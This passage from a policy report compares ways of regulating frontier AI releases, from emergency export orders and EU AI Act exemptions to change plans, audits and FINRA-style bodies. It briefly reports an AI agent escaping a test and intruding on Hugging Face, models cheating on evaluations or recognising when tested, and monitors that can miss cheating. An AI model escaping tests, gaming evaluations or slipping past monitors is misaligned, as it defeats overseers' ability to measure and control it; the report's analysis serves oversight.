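The Commission also has to determine whether the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release covers the incidents. According to Constantin, lawyers argued in October that it does, because both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking disagree and say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

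Both sides can find support in the Act. The exemption is broad, but the Act also requires companies to assess risks that stem from developing the most powerful models, a duty that would mean little if development were always exempt. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", but this is of limited help to the Commission because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an agent's escape from a test isn't planned. The outcome could depend heavily on whether the model being tested was already on sale, since the exemption covers only work done before that point.

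### Days for an order, months for a verdict

The table gives the intervals in each case. For the Hugging Face incident, they start from OpenAI's disclosure.

| Case | Starting point | First formal action or request | Time to action | Result | Time from action to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, US | Release, 9 June 2026 | Export order, 12 June | 3 days | Order lifted, 30 June; access back, 1 July | 18 days; 19 days |
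| GPT-5.6, US | Limited release, 26 June 2026 | Request before release | – | Public release, 9 July | 13 days from limited release |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Release, 30 November 2022 | Data order, 30 March 2023 | 120 days (10 from the data leak) | Service restored, 28 April 2023; fine, December 2024 | 29 days; almost 21 months |
| DeepSeek R1, Italy | Release, 20 January 2025 | Questions, 28 January; data order, 30 January | 8 days; 10 days | App gone from Italian app stores, 29 January | 1 day from the questions |
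| Hugging Face, California | Disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Subpoena, 30 September | 71 days | Lawsuit, 16 November | 47 days |
| Hugging Face, EU | Disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, reported by mid-October | About 12 weeks at most | No formal investigation by 6 December | – |

Governments can act within days if they already have an emergency power and someone has brought them a specific problem. Officials need a reason to worry before they issue an emergency order, but they don't have to prove that the company broke the law. The same regulator takes much longer to find out what happened and who is responsible, as the Garante's fine against OpenAI shows.

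An emergency order was also less necessary in the slower cases. By the time OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the intrusion was over, so officials were dealing with its causes and the risk of another. According to California's complaint, the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, so even a response as fast as the Fable 5 restriction, which took three days, would have come too late to stop it.

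A handful of well-known cases can't show how quickly governments usually respond, because they leave out models that officials examined and left alone, and dangers that no one reported. The Fable 5 order also depended on a tip from Amazon, a large company with its own researchers and good access to the White House. A government might take much longer to learn about a problem from an ordinary user.

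### What speed costs

The June letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern. The government didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether the department had skipped legally required public notice and consultation with other agencies. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities.

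Kessler later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the place for such assessments. But Transformer had reported that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision. If the government had published its reasons, it would have been easier to tell which account was right.

Without them, it was also hard to know whether the government was treating companies equally. *Just Security*'s "Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic 'Export Controls Directive'" found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in February, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This suggests that the government may have held a grudge, but doesn't prove it. Officials say they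 lost trust in Anthropic because of how it responded to their warning, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to hold back as well. A rule with a published threshold would have made such suspicions easier to check.

A sudden shutdown also harms people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it made defence harder by taking Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Some American organisations got it back after two weeks. The order could also have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the repair. Some European lawmakers described the American power as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to rely less on American AI.

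The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured some of this disruption during Italy's ChatGPT ban. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass internet blocks also rose. People's quick adaptation limited the damage and made the ban less effective.

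These drawbacks may be acceptable if the danger is serious, since a government can reverse a mistaken shutdown but not a successful attack on a hospital or power grid. But the same reasoning could justify almost any shutdown. It is more convincing when officials explain soon after the shutdown what they fear and what would end the order.

### Once anyone can download the model

The order against Fable 5 worked within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. The R Street Institute argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints. The company that runs a closed model serves as a similar chokepoint, but an open-weight model has none once people have started downloading it.

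Export law also helps less once a model is out, because the American rules exempt software that is already widely available, according to Harvard Law Review. An agency could still tell companies in its own country not to host an open-weight model, as the disappearance of DeepSeek's app suggests, or press the developer not to release the next version, but neither step would stop a criminal who already has a copy from using it.

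Four days after the US restricted Fable 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that CAISI later judged similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 was one of the models that could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. If those tests are right, anyone could download a model of roughly that ability while Fable 5 was still offline. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after its weights were public, when no single company could switch it off.

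## Ways to regulate that do not need a new decision for every release

Officials who review each model before its release, or restrict it afterwards, have to make a new decision every time, so their work grows with the number of releases. Some other ways of regulating avoid this. One way to compare them is by how much work each extra release creates for officials, but this doesn't measure how effective they are, since doing nothing would create no work at all.

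### Rules for the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. Its ongoing duties could range from publishing information about its safety tests to undergoing constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

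A covered developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, including those it is still training. It might also have to disclose big decisions between reports, such as one likely to increase capability sharply. A small update would create no work for officials, and nobody would have to decide whether a fine-tuned model counts as a new one.

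Rules for the whole company can also cover dangers that tests of a single model would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be far more dangerous together than either is alone. A developer might also fail to stop spies from stealing a valuable training method, a risk that model tests don't measure.

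American financial regulation often applies to whole institutions, with duties that vary by size. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why this approach suits banks better than drug companies. A drug that has already shipped rarely becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does later, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers are more like banks because they keep running and changing their models after release. California's quarterly reports on internal use and Illinois's annual audits already apply to companies, though both states still use a computing threshold to decide which companies are covered.

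One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, the split would be obvious. A harder objection for them is that a smaller company could release a dangerous model without having any duties. They concede that rules for the largest developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because those developers' models would pose risks that others don't.

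Standing duties can also be too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is truer of the American state laws than of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks. Under a law like California's, an inspector could confirm that a company had followed its own safety framework, but could do little if the framework was poor.

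### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. It normally evaluates a device once and requires a new submission for significant changes, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This is awkward for AI devices, which manufacturers can improve by retraining them on new data. Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer seek this advance approval by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" with the device.

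The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a three-part plan for updating AI in medical devices. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the AI, test the result and introduce the update, including the scores the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking the FDA again. If it departs from the plan, the FDA can seize the device or go to court.

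Fibresolve, an AI tool that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already been updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. Its developers also had to test it on patients whose data they hadn't used in training, and check that it did no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

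Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to using the plans have not been identified. The plans were also new, since the FDA authorised the first one in the third quarter of 2023 and issued final guidance only in December 2024.

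A bigger problem for frontier AI is that many changes fall outside a plan. The device has to keep its intended use, and the FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan doesn't permit "unrestricted model replacement". But a frontier developer replaces its model whenever it finishes a new training run, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

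A regulator could instead define the plan in terms of dangerous abilities. A developer might be free to release any version that stayed below an agreed score on hacking tests and whose filters blocked at least as many harmful requests as before. Cheaper variants and small updates could go out immediately, while a model with a large jump in ability would need a full review. This would work only with reliable tests, and some recent models cheat on tests or recognise when they are being tested. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how it counted cheating that a limit in hours would have meant very little.

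Small changes could also add up to a large one, as they did between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. An FDA rule helps with this problem. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an earlier one must use the version the FDA cleared, without later changes made under a plan. An AI regulator could likewise compare every update with the last version it approved.

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception for high-risk systems. A provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes it defined in advance during the first one. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition has to be.

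### Ten releases a year

Suppose a developer releases ten models a year, about OpenAI's pace in early 2026. If officials review each model, they make ten decisions. With a change plan, they might make three. They would approve the plan together with the first model, then separately review two later releases that don't fit the plan. The other seven fit the plan and need no new decision. With an annual audit, officials make one decision a year, about what to do with the auditor's findings. The table also shows what happens if the developer doubles its pace and four releases fall outside the plan.

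| Design | Official decisions for 10 releases | Official decisions for 20 releases | Releases that officials examine beforehand, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every model | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Approved change plan | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Annual audit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For five developers at the slower pace, the totals would be 50, 15 and 5 decisions a year. By comparison, NIST's target for 2027 is eight reports on frontier models.

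Approving a plan is harder than approving a model, because officials have to judge changes that nobody has made yet. If the plan took as much work as three ordinary reviews, the ten releases would take as much work as five reviews, half the work of reviewing every model. The advantage would disappear if most releases fell outside the plan.

An annual audit creates the least work but finds problems late. If the ten releases are spread evenly over a year and the audit comes at the end, the average model has been out for about six months by then. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT sooner than that, so an auditor might find problems in a model that hardly anyone still used. Audits are therefore better at finding weaknesses that persist from one model to the next, such as poor security or rushed testing, than at catching a single dangerous model. A government could combine an audit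 with a change plan, which would take four decisions for ten releases.

### Private auditors and a standards body

A government can also have private organisations examine models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Officials would supervise a few certifiers instead of reviewing every release.

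Developers could choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers could compete for their business by lowering their standards. Frontier AI certification is too new to have a track record, but other industries have had this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three co-authors found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

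An AI law could copy this arrangement. Illinois bars auditors with a financial interest in a developer, but developers still hire their own auditors. According to Kornbluh, a federal bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs goes further by having the government assign testers to check models before companies release them or use them widely in-house. Kornbluh also describes a plan associated with California's governor, Gavin Newsom, under which state-licensed auditors would oversee the largest developers continuously.

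Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body in July 2026. He based the idea on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC has governed financial markets through such self-regulatory bodies since 1934, according to Lawfare.

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, proposes that a body use a set of tests to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every three months, and eventually write some that developers couldn't see in advance.

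Each frontier release would still need its own review, but this would move the work from a small government office to an organisation with more money. Hassabis expects most of the funding to come from the industry. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, whereas most of the new positions planned for CAISI would pay less than a fifth of that.

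A regulatory body that depends on the industry for money and expertise could end up serving the industry. Thomas would fund the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no developer had much financial influence over it. He would also give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public seats to the industry's 10. A government supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. Thomas also expects some developers to support enforcement, because each would want its rivals examined.

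Critics doubt that FINRA is a good model without the SEC and the laws behind it. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal securities laws as well as standards the industry developed. Frontier AI has no comparable federal law. Ramzanali and Lenhart also quote the group Better Markets, which found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's help. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts self-regulation only as one part of a system. Thomas agrees that a complete version of the FINRA model needs legislation.

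Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a regulator modeled on FINRA in July. A draft executive order to create one circulated inside the administration, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes the order as stalled.

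### An agency that can update its own rules

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. Such an agency could change an outdated threshold, such as 10^26 operations, without waiting for a new law. Its workload for each release would depend on the kind of rules it wrote.

A framework from Senator Mark Kelly, which Kornbluh describes, could limit the work each release creates for regulators. Technical and national security agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already use similar biosafety levels. If a new model had the same hazard level as the last one, the developer would already know which safeguards it needed. Officials might have to step in only when a model reached a higher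 level or someone disputed its classification.

Agencies can also miss deadlines for writing rules, so Kornbluh suggests default rules that take effect automatically when they do. Congress did this with hazardous waste in 1984, when it gave the Environmental Protection Agency fixed dates for setting treatment standards. If the agency was late, companies would lose the right to put the waste in landfills, so the industry had a reason to want the standards finished. The EU did nearly the opposite with its high-risk AI rules, postponing companies' duties when the standards weren't ready.

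Political control is harder to avoid. Kornbluh notes that Supreme Court rulings now let presidents dismiss the leaders of most independent agencies at will, and that judges no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the law. She wants the agency to have its own source of funding, and points out that the FDA spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs, about 200 times CAISI's budget. But money doesn't help much if the president appoints someone who won't use it, so Kornbluh would write specific duties into the law and let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules.

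These protections make the agency less flexible, since detailed duties in a law are the first to go out of date. Kelly's framework partly avoids this because the law would set the deadline and leave the technical content to experts. Thomas thinks a new independent agency would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. He prefers a private body, partly because the president couldn't fire its board.

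### Regulators that use AI

Regulators could use AI to run tests, search a model's records for suspicious behaviour and compare companies' reports. They would still have to make as many decisions, but each would take less staff time. METR, which is not a government body, used an automated monitor to search GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts for cheating, which left staff only a small share to read. The monitor can miss cheating, especially if it has the same blind spots as the model under test.

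Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI could help agencies gather information, reason and make decisions, and could make their reasoning easier for outsiders to examine. The economist Broughel replies in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that agencies often perform badly because of their incentives, not because they lack information. An agency that has already decided could use AI to justify its decision more convincingly.

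Broughel also warns that companies and campaigners will have the same tools. American agencies must consider public comments on proposed rules, and in a survey of 52 government offices, almost all said comments had led to at least some substantive changes. But when a federal agency proposed repealing its internet rules in 2017, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fabricated, according to New York's attorney general. AI makes fabricated comments much easier to write and harder to tell from expert ones, so agencies may start to ignore all comments. A developer could similarly send a regulator more plausible safety documents than it can review.

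Caputo responds that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to check what agencies do. He accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably also necessary. Broughel's objection applies more to writing rules than to testing models, because good writing can't change whether a model broke into a test system, though even a clear result helps only if officials act on it.

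### Effects on the race itself

Faster tests and annual audits help regulators cope with frequent releases, but they do little to change a developer's reasons for hurrying, because whoever launches first still gets the customers. An audit could change this if a bad result were expensive, but Illinois's fines are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue.

A change plan does more to encourage small steps, because a developer can release a small, predictable update immediately but has to wait for a review before releasing a much more powerful model. The effect would be weak if the wait were only 30 days and the new model could win a large share of the market. The developer could also use that model internally during the review, unless the rules covered internal use too.

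When every competitor has to take a test, none can gain an advantage by skipping it. This applies to the later stage of Hassabis's proposal and to the agency that Amodei wants, but in Hassabis's voluntary stage, a developer could launch sooner by staying out. Hassabis would also let the standards body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Kornbluh mentions a more drastic proposal from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. If a government could enforce such a ban, developers would lose one of their main reasons to race.

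Ball's certificates could make the race worse. The threat of paying damages gives a developer a reason to be careful even when a rival is close, and a certified developer would face less of that threat. Whether replacing some liability with certification made AI safer would depend on how much the certifier demanded, which is another reason not to let developers choose their own certifier.
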